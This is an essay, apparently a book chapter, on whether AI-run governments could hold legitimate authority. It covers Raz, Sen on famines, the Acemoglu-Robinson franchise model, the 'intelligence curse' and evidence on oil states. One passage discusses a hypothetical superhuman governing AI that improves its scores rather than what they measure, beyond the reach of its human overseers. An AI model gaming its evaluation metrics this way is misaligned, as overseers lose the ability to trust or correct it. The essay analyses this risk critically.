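Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, opposes expert rule without relying on that requirement. He accepts for the sake of argument that an expert's authority comes from the help she gives, but points out that people get this help only if they can tell who the expert is. If several agencies claim to be the one that scores 95, and the others give worthless directions, the woman must pick the right one about 74 times in 100 to do better than she would on her own, since 95 per cent of 74 is just over 70. She must pick it about 84 times in 100 to do better than she would with the human agency. Both thresholds are lower if the impostors are sometimes right.

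People can often recognise expertise in others. Viehoff cannot make shoes, but he can tell a good shoemaker because he knows whether shoes fit. But a person can judge someone's record of moral decisions only by her own moral views. People with different views will therefore pick different experts, and no single expert will have the authority over nearly everyone that a government must have.

This objection is weaker for technical questions. Viehoff imagines a doctor on a plane telling another passenger how to revive a man who has had a heart attack. The passenger should obey, even if the doctor knows no more than anyone else about whether people have a duty to save lives. Laws usually also depend on judgements about what matters. When a government requires parents to send their children to school, for example, it has to judge how much education matters compared with everything else. An AI-run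 agency could quite easily acquire the doctor's kind of authority, but its score would not entitle it to settle what matters most.

Viehoff allows that people may obey an expert without knowing that she is one, as children obey their parents. Citizens could likewise obey an agency simply because it is the official one. This would keep them from picking different experts, but he thinks such a policy is very unlikely to be worth adopting. He does not object to voters choosing representatives for their expertise, since their authority then comes from the office. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis itself fails to capture the conditions under which a democratic government is legitimate.

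### Groups that are better than their members

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would question whether the AI-run agency is better than the people. She argues that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a few experts because its members look at problems differently and make different mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how this can happen with simple majority votes. If people who are each right 70% of the time vote independently, the majority in a group of five is right about 84% of the time, which is already better than the human agency. In a group of fifteen, the majority is right about 95% of the time, the same as the AI-run agency.

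This result depends heavily on the voters being independent. If all fifteen make the same mistakes, together they are right 70 times in 100, the same as any one of them. Real voters share newspapers, friends and prejudices. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems could change people's opinions in a short conversation, so voters who all consulted the same few systems might become less independent than they are now. Landemore relies on differences in how people think as well as on counting votes, and juries and citizens' assemblies can be organised to bring out those differences.

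Her argument also has to hold as AI improves. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that the argument assumes a broadly shared human way of thinking, and that nobody has shown whether the argument extends to a system that thinks very differently from any group of people. If a future agency scored 99, a democrat who defended democracy only on the grounds that it makes better decisions would have to hope that voters could do as well.

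### Who decides what people need

A score needs a standard, which in practice someone has to choose. A care home might report excellent figures for its residents' weight, medication and falls. The residents would also like to choose when they get up and to have visitors in the evening, but the form covers neither, so the managers could honestly believe they were meeting every need.

Raz thinks people's reasons are facts, so rulers cannot define needs as they please. On his view, the residents have a reason to want visitors even if no one measures it. But somebody still has to discover that reason, and the residents are usually the best source. A ruler can survey them, as the rulers in the test case do, and can also drop a question once the answers become embarrassing. Governments of all kinds choose convenient measures of success, but an opposition party or a free newspaper can propose others.

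Raz could have been clearer about whether the people under an authority must be able to check its record. He revised parts of his account in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), and in a passage that Kirby quotes from it, Raz insists that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, because otherwise they would obey the right authority only by luck. But elsewhere Raz defended governments that act on true beliefs about the good life even when citizens hold false ones. Kirby thinks Raz has to choose. If people must have good grounds for believing that an authority serves them, they still rely on their own judgement when they obey it. If they don't need such grounds, a government can be legitimate over citizens who have no idea that it serves them well.

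AI makes this choice important because, on the stricter reading, an excellent AI-run agency that nobody could check would have no authority. Placani criticises the whole account over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, so the condition may be too demanding even for ordinary governments.

### Who notices when the service fails

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, warned in 2016 that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", could leave people subject to decisions they can't understand or help make. He expected algorithms to become more appealing as their results improved, and he doubted that people could limit their use or adapt enough to understand how they reach their results. His concern also covers software that only advises officials, because an official who can't evaluate advice will tend to accept it.

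Rost considers an extreme case, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human institution. The system has a limited mandate and needs regular reauthorisation, and human bodies can suspend or replace it. He thinks Raz's account offers the most promising way to justify such a system, because people would need to assess only its results. They already do this with central banks. Legislators with a few staff economists can see whether a bank has met its inflation target, question its governor and eventually appoint a new one.

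That method becomes less reliable when the gap in ability is very large. The system's actions could change so much about the world that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also predict how people would measure its performance and improve its scores instead of what they were meant to measure. The overseers would then need better measures, and finding them might require abilities that only the system has. Christiano's demand that people be able to see that they are being treated as equals faces the same difficulty, because citizens might be treated as equals and still be unable to tell.

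The problem is real, but Rost probably overstates how hopeless people's position would be. An ordinary person can tell that she is hungry, that her father died waiting for an operation or that the police have taken her neighbour away. But she may not be able to tell whether these things happen to many other people or whether a better government could have prevented them. Rost also considers only one system, and he acknowledges that several systems checking one another might change some of his conclusions. He suggests restricting such systems to areas where people can assess the results, which fits Viehoff's distinction between the doctor on the plane and the legislature.

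### Famines and newspapers

The Indian economist Amartya Sen offered historical evidence that people are more likely to have their needs met when they can hold rulers to account. He claimed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. A famine in Bengal killed two to three million people in 1943, under British rule. After independence, India had serious droughts and crop failures but no famine on that scale. China had a famine after Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation, in 1958. The famine killed about thirty million people by Sen's account, and the government kept its disastrous policies for three years.

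Sen gave two explanations for why democracies prevent famines. The first is that elected rulers can lose office over a famine, even though they would not starve in it. A famine usually threatens only a small part of the population, whose votes alone would seldom decide an election, so opposition parties and newspapers are needed to make sure other voters hear about the hungry. The second is that newspapers and opposition parties also inform the government. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and Sen reports that the central government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

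Later critics found possible exceptions. Olivier Rubin, a Danish political scientist, pointed to hunger crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Researchers disagree about how many people died and which of these crises count as famines. Democracy's effect is also hard to separate from that of wealth, because rich countries rarely have famines under any system, and many dictatorships have avoided them too.

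Sen never thought that elections were enough to feed people. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, led to more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. The press covers famines but usually not the deaths of children after years of poor food. Accountability seems to work best on failures that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on the government.

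Sen's strict claim is therefore doubtful, but his explanation holds up better. It is especially relevant to labour-replacing AI because the people most at risk in a famine tend to be landless labourers and others who contribute little tax revenue. If elections and publicity protected them, accountability can help people with very little economic leverage.

AI could do part of the newspapers' work. A government with good sensors and accurate software would probably detect a food shortage before any reporter did, without relying on officials who might inflate harvest figures to protect their careers. This weakens Sen's point about information, at least if the people who run the software do not alter its reports. His point about incentives still holds, because a ruler who cannot lose office may read an accurate report of hunger and do nothing.

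### How far good service justifies the comfortable state

Hobbes would tell the residents of the test case to obey, since the state protects them. But he could no longer assure them that the rulers' own interests will keep them safe, because the rulers get their wealth from the AI firms and rely on machines for security.

Raz's account supports the state's authority over much of what it does. If the state's AI systems diagnose illness and inspect food better than the residents could, and the residents have good grounds for believing this, they should generally follow the state's directions on those subjects. The account gives much less support to the state's authority to decide how to divide the income or how much privacy to give up for safety, where Viehoff's objection applies and a high score means little. If the rulers halved everyone's income to build themselves palaces, that order would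 have no authority, because they would not have based it on any reason that applies to the residents.

In a world of advanced AI, the standard of service still condemns bad rulers and rules out some political orders. It does not require that residents choose their rulers or be able to remove them. Accountability is a means to good service, because it helps people find out whether the service is good and gives the rulers a reason to keep it so. In the test case, the residents know the state's record mainly from what the rulers have published, and even if it has been excellent so far, they have no way to correct the state's performance if it gets worse. The state could address this by letting outsiders inspect the hospitals, report what they find and dismiss the people responsible for failures. If the outsiders could also dismiss the rulers, the state would no longer be the test case.

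## How dependence on workers and taxpayers made rulers answer

A ruler who cannot lose office has little reason to fix a failing service, so it matters how people gained leverage over their rulers. The usual explanation is that rulers needed people's work and taxes. Most writers who expect AI to weaken democracy rely on this explanation, so their argument depends on how well the historical evidence supports it.

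### The bargain over taxes and work

Hobbes saw that a king who goes to war depends on what his subjects have. They can hide the harvest, work slowly, move away or attack the tax collector. The king can send troops to collect, but he has to feed them. Suppose they take 20 sacks of grain from each household and keeping them in the field uses up 8, which leaves him 12. If each household agreed to hand over 15 sacks and checking used up only one, he would have 14. He should therefore be willing to give the households something in return, such as a court that settles disputes or an assembly that can refuse new taxes, provided he loses less than 2 sacks per household by doing so.

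Charles Tilly, an American sociologist, argued in 1990 that European rulers built their states largely through bargains like this, as they struggled to pay for wars. Margaret Levi, an American political scientist, explained in 1988 why collecting taxes by agreement is cheaper than collecting them by force. Most people pay without close supervision if they believe that the ruler keeps his promises and that their neighbours pay too. Kulveit and colleagues draw on both writers when they claim that dependence on citizens pushed states to educate them and give them political rights.

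Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their essays *The Intelligence Curse*, describe schooling as an investment that earns the state a return. Engineers pay more tax than illiterate labourers, so a state that wants revenue builds schools. It also benefits from providing roads, honest courts and a safety net for people who risk starting a business.

The hope of a return can make rulers provide good services for as long as they bring that return, but it doesn't let anyone demand reasons or dismiss a minister. A farmer has the same kind of reason to feed his oxen, and he doesn't answer to them. To demand reasons or dismiss a minister, people must be able to withhold something or threaten the ruler's hold on power. Drago and Laine count this ability as a separate reason why the powerful attend to people, and AI need not affect both reasons equally.

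### What a revolt is worth

In the nineteenth century, rich European elites gave votes to poor people who would predictably use them to tax the rich. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) attributed this to fear of revolution. In their model, a rich elite holds power at first, but a poor majority can revolt and seize the country's productive property. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the property. The poor share what is left, and the elite get nothing.

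The poor gain from a revolt if the elite's share of income is larger than the share that the revolt would destroy. Suppose the elite take 40% of a country's income and a revolt would destroy 30%. The poor have 60% now and would have 70% of the old income afterwards. If the elite took only 20%, a revolt would reduce the poor's share of the old income from 80% to 70%, so they would not revolt.

The larger the elite's share of income, the more they must give up to prevent a revolt. In a hypothetical country of 100 people with a mean income of 100, ten people belong to the elite, who can tax everyone at the same rate and share out the proceeds equally. If the elite receive 40% of all income before tax, a tax of about 33% makes everyone else as well off as a revolt would. If they receive 80%, the tax has to be about 71%.

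| | Elite take 40% | Elite take 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Income of each elite member | 400 | 800 |
| Income of each other person | 67 | 22 |
| What each other person would have after a successful revolt | 78 | 78 |
| Flat tax that prevents a revolt | 33% | 71% |
| Income of each elite member after this tax | 300 | 300 |

The elite end up with the same 300 each, because buying peace always leaves them with the 30% of income that a revolt would have destroyed. If the threat of revolt were constant and certain, they would gain nothing by taking a larger share of the same total.

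### Why payments were not enough

Real threats to the elite come and go. A bad harvest or a lost war may bring crowds into the streets, but a year later the crowds have gone home and the elite have no reason to keep paying the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a commitment problem. The elite would like to promise future payments, but the poor know the elite will break that promise once the danger has passed.

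Suppose the poor in the more equal country look ten years ahead, and they could revolt this year but not in the other nine. Revolting would give each of them about 778 over the ten years. Even if the elite shared all income equally this year and then stopped, each poor person would get 100 once and 67 nine times, or about 700. They would do better to revolt, so the elite have to offer something that lasts. The vote lets the poor majority set the tax every year, including the years when they could not revolt.

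A frequent threat can make the elite less likely to extend the vote. If the threat came back in four of the ten years, equal sharing in those years would bring each poor person about 800, and the elite could keep the peace without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got democracy. Adult men could vote for the German parliament after 1870, but it could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. In the country where the elite take 80%, the threat would have to return in eight years out of ten for payments alone to keep the peace, so inequality makes it harder for the elite to avoid extending the vote.

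Britain fits the model better than Germany does. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, after two decades of riots, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". After the resulting Act of 1832, still only 813,000 of about 24 million people could vote. A further reform in 1867, the year after riots in Hyde Park, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Public services then expanded, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% by 1900. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927.

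Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI. The first is that voters can tax the rich only up to a certain rate, above which the rich move their property to where the state cannot tax it. In the country where the elite take 80%, the vote would prevent a revolt only if the state could collect 71%, which would be difficult if AI companies could move their profits abroad. The second is that the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that coups happen, but they think it is hard to exclude people once political parties have formed. Part of that difficulty comes from people's ability to resist, so a vote won through leverage could become easier to take away as people lost that leverage.

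### Fear, ideas and party rivalry

A government's fear of revolution in 1848 is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked at revolutions in other countries. News of an uprising abroad encourages rebels at home and alarms their rulers, and the rulers' own policies are unlikely to have caused the uprising. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 largest in their main analysis, checking whether neighbouring countries gave more men the vote soon afterwards.

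In twelve Western European countries, each additional revolution abroad was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and the long-run effect was around 30 points. In a separate analysis of when reforms happened, an additional revolution was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of reform, which would raise a 10% chance of reform in a given year to about 16%.

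A wave of liberal ideas could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen allowed for this by comparing countries within the same short periods and by counting each country's liberal writers, at home and in exile. The estimated effect of foreign revolutions remained, although it was less precise when they compared countries within single years. They also calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the main result. This is good evidence that fear of revolt contributed to reform. It is weaker evidence about the role of dependence on workers and taxpayers, because people can threaten a government that doesn't need their work or taxes.

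Acemoglu and Robinson reject the view that elites extended the vote because they came to believe in equality. Rousseau's ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany did not become democracies until about 1918. But they make a large exception for women, who are half of all adults. They think British women got the vote in 1918 and 1928 mainly because attitudes had changed. Women's votes did not threaten to move much money from rich to poor, so elites had less reason to resist.

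Rivalry within the elite is another possible cause. In 1867, the British Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a bolder reform than the Liberal one he had helped defeat the year before, and he may have hoped the new voters would support him in gratitude. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out that his reform expanded the electorate by 145% in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties expected reform and each wanted to control its details. Rivalry could still explain why a threat led to one reform and not another, and it gives parties a continuing reason to compete for the votes of people who could never threaten a revolt.

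Differences between rich countries today are also hard to explain by fear of revolution alone. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) compares countries using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. In 2019, the United States, the United Kingdom and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits, with coefficients between 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the coefficient was 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in the United Kingdom and 0.273 in Finland. Ova, an independent researcher, concludes that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires. That would mean the Finnish elite was far more frightened than the American one, which is difficult to believe. Finland's institutions and its citizens' ideas about fairness probably account for much of the difference.

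### Why a falling labour share is not enough

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. The rest goes to owners of capital such as land, buildings and machines. If AI replaced workers, the labour share would fall and the elite's share of income would rise. Suppose the ten members of the elite earn a tenth of all wages and own 85% of the capital. They take 40% of national income when the labour share is 60%, and would take 80% if it fell to about 7%.

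If nothing else changes, a fall in the labour share makes a revolt more attractive and so strengthens the threat. Suppose people who join a failed revolt are left with nothing. In the country where the elite take 40%, each person outside the elite risks an income of 67 to get 78, so someone who goes by the average outcome would join only if the chance of success was above 86%. In the country where the elite take 80%, each risks only 22 and would join at any chance above about 29%.

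The pessimistic case also needs something else to change, and one possibility is that strikes lose their force. A strike is a much less desperate step than a revolt because it hurts the employer without anyone having to seize a factory, and workers can call it off if the employer gives in. If machines keep the factory running, the strikers lose their wages but the employer loses very little, which would leave people with only the dangerous option of revolt.

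Repression could also become more effective. If a revolt in the more unequal country had a 50% chance of success, the elite could prevent it with a tax of 21%, and each of them would keep 650 instead of 300. If the chance were below 29%, they would not have to pay anything. A revolt's chance of success depends largely on whether soldiers and police obey orders.

The fall in the labour share that makes the poor readier to revolt would also give the elite more reason to pay for repression. In Aidt and Jensen's model, elites choose between repressing people and giving them the vote, and they repress if it is cheap or if they would lose a lot under democracy. Even if voters demanded only as much as a revolt would bring them, democracy would cost each elite member 100 a year in the more equal country and 500 in the unequal one. Von Knebel (2025) makes a similar point in *When We Are No Longer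 Needed*, where he expects democracy to cost technology billionaires more as inequality grows.

AI might also change how much a revolt destroys. Acemoglu and Robinson note that rebels can seize land more easily than skills, which are in people's heads. Data centres are more like land, so rebels might capture an AI economy almost intact. But the owners might be able to lock or erase the software before they fled. If a revolt would destroy 85% of income, it would not be worth attempting even where the elite took 80%, because only 15% would be left and the rest of the population already had 20%.

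### Three arguments about AI

Drago and Laine focus on incentives. They use "the intelligence curse" to describe states and companies that earn their money from AI and so stop investing in people, and they compare this with what happens in some oil states. In the essay on the social contract in *The Intelligence Curse*, they accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a while, but they think incentives usually win eventually because states compete. A state that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay everyone a basic income, for example, might fall behind a rival that did not. They also draw on ancient history, when bronze was so scarce that a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else, and power became less concentrated once plentiful iron could arm large numbers of ordinary men. They expect AI to concentrate power, more like bronze than iron.

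Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxpayers could lose influence, and so could the officials, judges and police who interpret rules and sometimes refuse to apply them. This could happen without anyone intending it, as one office after another adopted faster and cheaper AI systems. Politicians might also lose control if they relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law meant. Drago and Laine mostly worry about powerful people who no longer need the rest of us, while Kulveit and colleagues think it is possible that no human ends up in charge.

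Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more cautious about how likely this is. He calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. In it, AI ends the mutual dependence between people who own capital and people who work. The elite then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He adds that AI companies could pressure a country as strikers once pressured employers, by cutting off access to systems it cannot run without. He also thinks people might stop learning skills they expect machines to have, which would make them easier to replace and reduce their leverage faster than the technology alone would.

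Carvalho's point about companies that can go on strike is the most useful addition, because it concerns leverage over states that still want to serve their citizens. An elected government with a loyal army could still have to give way to a supplier. His claim about basic income is less convincing. If AI raised the mean income in the imaginary country from 100 to 1,000, the elite could give each of the other 90 people an income of 100 for 9% of total income. Some rulers would surely pay that much out of decency or to avoid trouble.

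Drago and Laine answer that greed and competition have no natural limit, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power. This is uncertain as a prediction that people will be poor, but it is much stronger as a warning about security, because residents who depend on their rulers' decency can do nothing if the next rulers have less of it. All three arguments better support the claim that people would lose their leverage over the powerful than the claim that the powerful would let them starve.

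### Whether the rich need customers

Business owners might protect ordinary people because they need someone to buy their products. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) describes an economy in which AI replaces skilled workers and the owners of advanced technology, whom Saint-Paul calls oligarchs, decide government policy. People buy necessities first and luxuries as their incomes rise, so the makers of luxuries lose their customers when the skilled middle class disappears.

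Suppose each remaining worker earns 100 and every good costs 10, of which 5 is profit. Each worker buys the ten most necessary goods. If the government taxes all profits at one third and pays the money out as a basic income, each worker gets an extra 20 and can buy twelve goods. The oligarch who makes the twelfth good goes from having no customers to earning 3.33 per sale, so he supports the tax. The oligarch who makes the most necessary good, perhaps bread, would have sold it anyway, and the tax cuts his profit per sale from 5 to 3.33.

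If a luxury producer decides, he will choose a tax just high enough for people to afford his product, or restrict AI if the state cannot collect that much. But if the oligarchs compete by lobbying, the makers of necessities win and there is no redistribution. In the example, the tax lowers the oligarchs' combined profit from 50 to 40 per worker, so opponents of the tax can outbid its supporters.

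In Saint-Paul's model, workers still earn a wage for unskilled work, and his result depends on it. If that wage fell to zero, nobody would buy anything, there would be no profits from mass production to tax, and the basic income would be zero too. A company gains nothing by giving people money just so that they can spend it on its products. Drago and Laine expect much of the economy to run without ordinary customers, as companies sell one another land, energy and computing power. So the need for customers might protect people while work is only partly automated, but it would do little for them once machines did nearly all of it. Even before then, it would give them an income but no control over who ruled.

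### Pensioners and disabled people

Pensioners do not work and many disabled people cannot, yet in most democracies they can vote and receive public money. If rulers looked after people only because they were useful, we would expect these groups to have lost both long ago.

A defender of the dependence argument can reply that workers do have leverage, and that they have reason to use it for pensioners because they have parents and expect to be old themselves. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced old-age pensions in 1889 to win over the working class. The pensions began at 70, an age that many workers would never reach, but the promise mattered to people who were still in the factories. Pensioners also have votes, which Drago and Laine recognise as a separate source of power. A government that abolished pensions would lose the next election and face strikes by people who had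 never drawn one.

This reply explains pensions well, but it is less good at explaining why states pay for the lifelong care of people with severe disabilities, who are few and often have no influential relatives. Voters and courts seem to have accepted that these people are owed support. Moral beliefs can therefore protect people who have no leverage of their own, at least where others have enough leverage to act on those beliefs.

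Pensioners keep their votes and benefits after they stop working, so a person does not have to be useful to be safe. But pensioners have a working majority to support them, and labour-replacing AI would put nearly everyone in their position at once, with no such majority left. Nobody has experience of a state like that, so it is unclear whether it would go on honouring votes and benefits when hardly anyone in it was useful.

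### How much leverage has gone so far

Kulveit and colleagues put the US labour share at around 60% for more than a century, through the arrival of tractors, assembly lines and computers. Some official measures show it falling by several points after about 2000, but most of that fall came too early for modern AI to have caused it. Even a ten-point drop would leave it far above the 7% at which the elite in the imaginary country took four-fifths of all income.

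The pattern is similar for taxes. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average state's revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago and Laine compare this with oil's share of revenue, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A state that got that much of its revenue from AI companies would have much less to fear from a tax boycott. Rich states were far from that point in 2022, when the present wave of AI products was just beginning.

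Both measures would probably be late to show that workers had lost leverage. A company might still employ a thousand translators after buying software that could, for a month, do their work adequately. The labour share would not have moved, but the translators could no longer win a strike. Better indicators would be whether strikes still succeed in the occupations where AI is most capable, and whether pay there keeps up with pay elsewhere. AI could also strengthen workers' bargaining position for a time. Von Knebel points out that some earlier technologies did this by making workers more productive, and AI that still needs a skilled person to direct it could do the same.

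People who expect to keep their jobs have little reason to use their votes to prepare for unemployment. In a July 2023 Pew Research Center survey, which Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% thought it would affect their own job.

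## What oil-funded states show

No state has yet replaced its workers with machines, but several have needed little tax from their citizens. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, Libya and others have at times got more than half of their revenue from selling oil. If their citizens refused to pay taxes, their governments would lose little revenue. These states are the closest existing test of how rulers treat people whose money they do not need, and Drago and Laine modelled the "intelligence curse" on them.

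### How oil money could protect rulers

A barrel of oil may cost $10 to produce and sell for $70. The $60 difference is rent, meaning income from owning something scarce rather than from working. A rentier state gets most of its income from rent. According to *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi defined the term more narrowly in 1987. He required that foreigners pay the rent, that the state receive it directly, and that only a few people do the work that produces it, while everyone else just spends the money or passes it on.

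Giacomo Luciani argued that a government with enough oil money will tax people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay no taxes are less likely to demand a say in government. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar had to answer to local merchants to some extent before they had oil money, and less afterward. In Jordan, which relied on foreign aid and money sent home by citizens working abroad, demands for political representation grew when both fell in the 1980s.

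Oil can also pay for patronage, such as public jobs, subsidies and favours for people who might otherwise cause trouble. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped keep a single party in power. Oil can pay for repression too. During a boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo's government built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

If low taxes keep people quiet, a government that starts taxing them should face more demands. But if repression is the reason, they may want democracy as much as anyone else and be unable to get it.

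### Ross's first test

Ross, an American political scientist, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He measured each state's reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of national income, and allowed for average income, religion, OECD membership and the state's score five years earlier. Relying on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. The rentier theory predicts this difference, because farming employs many more people and brings the state little rent.

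The harm was greater in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. His model predicted a loss of 0.93 points after five years if average income had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

Ross had less success explaining how oil causes this harm. When he added the share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. These tests, which Ross considered crude, leave most of the effect unexplained.

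Ross's measure of oil also makes a badly governed country with no other industry look reliant on oil, even if it produces very little. Permanent differences between countries could distort his results too. Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides its oil, and some of those might account for its absolute monarchy. To rule out such differences, Ross also compared each country only with itself at other times. The effect of oil was then no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

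### Two centuries of data and one decade of change

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used that comparison in a much larger challenge to the idea of a resource curse. They collected data going back to 1800 and asked whether countries became less democratic as their income from oil and minerals rose. Of 53 countries that relied on such resources, they found eight that might have suffered politically, 19 that seemed to have benefited and 26 with no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

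Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then renegotiated the contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate, they raised their share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The rentier theory is about money that rulers control, so it predicts little effect before that change and a larger one afterwards.

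The yearly chance that a country would become a democracy followed this pattern:

| Period | Oil income of $100 per person or less | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

The differences between the later figures add up over time. If the rate stays at 3.70% a year, a country has a 56% chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years. The chance is 29% at a rate of 1.56% and 15% at 0.74%.

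Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil democratized further and faster. Haber and Menaldo looked only at the oil states, so they saw little harm from oil. A drug trial without a control group can mislead in the same way, since patients may improve slightly on a drug that keeps them from recovering fully.

The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, a rise of about $2,600 per person in yearly oil income lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. They think the model understates the effect on dictatorships because it also includes democracies, where oil seems to make no difference on average. They also say they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, because records of when each government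 took control are too unreliable.

Other researchers have tried to rule out reverse causation, in which bad politics affects oil production. Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) used the timing and size of oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than production does. He found that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, pushed a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. In Tsui's column *More oil, less democracy* (2011), the figure is about 15 points for countries that were not already democracies, roughly the gap between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. It nearly doubles once he allows for the quality of the oil and the cost of extracting it. Oil that is cheap to extract does more harm, as one would expect if rent is the cause. But his estimates became less precise when he measured discoveries per person.

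*The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy 2019) predicted oil production from the location of sedimentary basins, where petroleum can form. It found that oil raises average income but impedes democracy and the state's ability to collect taxes. Lall filled in the missing figures in Haber and Menaldo's data with repeated statistical estimates and found support for Andersen and Ross. But *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per person on democracy scores, civil liberties or political rights.

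On balance, oil money probably has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980. The evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker.

### Whether taxpayers demand more

If low taxes are part of the explanation, governments that rely more on taxes and less on other income should be more democratic. Haber and Menaldo had good figures on revenue sources for only 18 countries. In *Taxation, Non-tax Revenue and Democracy* (2018), Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal used a newer dataset covering far more countries and found that such governments do tend to be more democratic. This does not show whether paying tax makes people demand more of their government or whether democracies are better at collecting tax.

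In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel tested the first possibility in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors to some of 356 neighbourhoods, selected by lottery, and not to the others. Most residents had never before had a formal tax bill. The share of property owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an assessment of its work, an increase of nearly a third, even though taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

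Weigel also found that people in the taxed neighbourhoods came to see the government as more capable and more legitimate. A state that asks people for taxes may therefore draw more criticism and also be seen as more legitimate.

In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler describes an experiment with nearly 1,900 people in a district of Java, Indonesia. She led some to think of the district's budget as their own taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the district's leaders. But people in the windfall group also became more willing to act when she told them how the district spent its money. This is encouraging, because a state that lives on AI profits could publish its accounts even if it no longer taxed wages. People may also watch public money closely if they regard it as theirs, which is how many Alaskans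 regard the oil fund that pays them a yearly dividend.

Both experiments measured what people asked for, and neither gave anyone the power to dismiss an official. Rulers can ignore a well-attended meeting. John Waterbury, a specialist in Middle Eastern politics, argued that harsh taxes in the region had caused rural revolts but not pressure for democracy. Ross's figures suggest that people respond to higher taxes quickly or not at all, since the effect faded within two or three years. Taxation probably encourages people to make demands, but they still need a way to enforce them.

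### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Rulers funded by oil do not all treat their people alike. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships that each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor when Sultan Qaboos and Teodoro Obiang came to power in the 1970s.

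| Child deaths per thousand live births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because it began producing oil on a large scale only in the mid-1990s, almost thirty years after Oman. But by 2010 it had been rich for over a decade, Obiang's small circle had kept most of the money, and children were still more likely to die there than in much poorer African countries.

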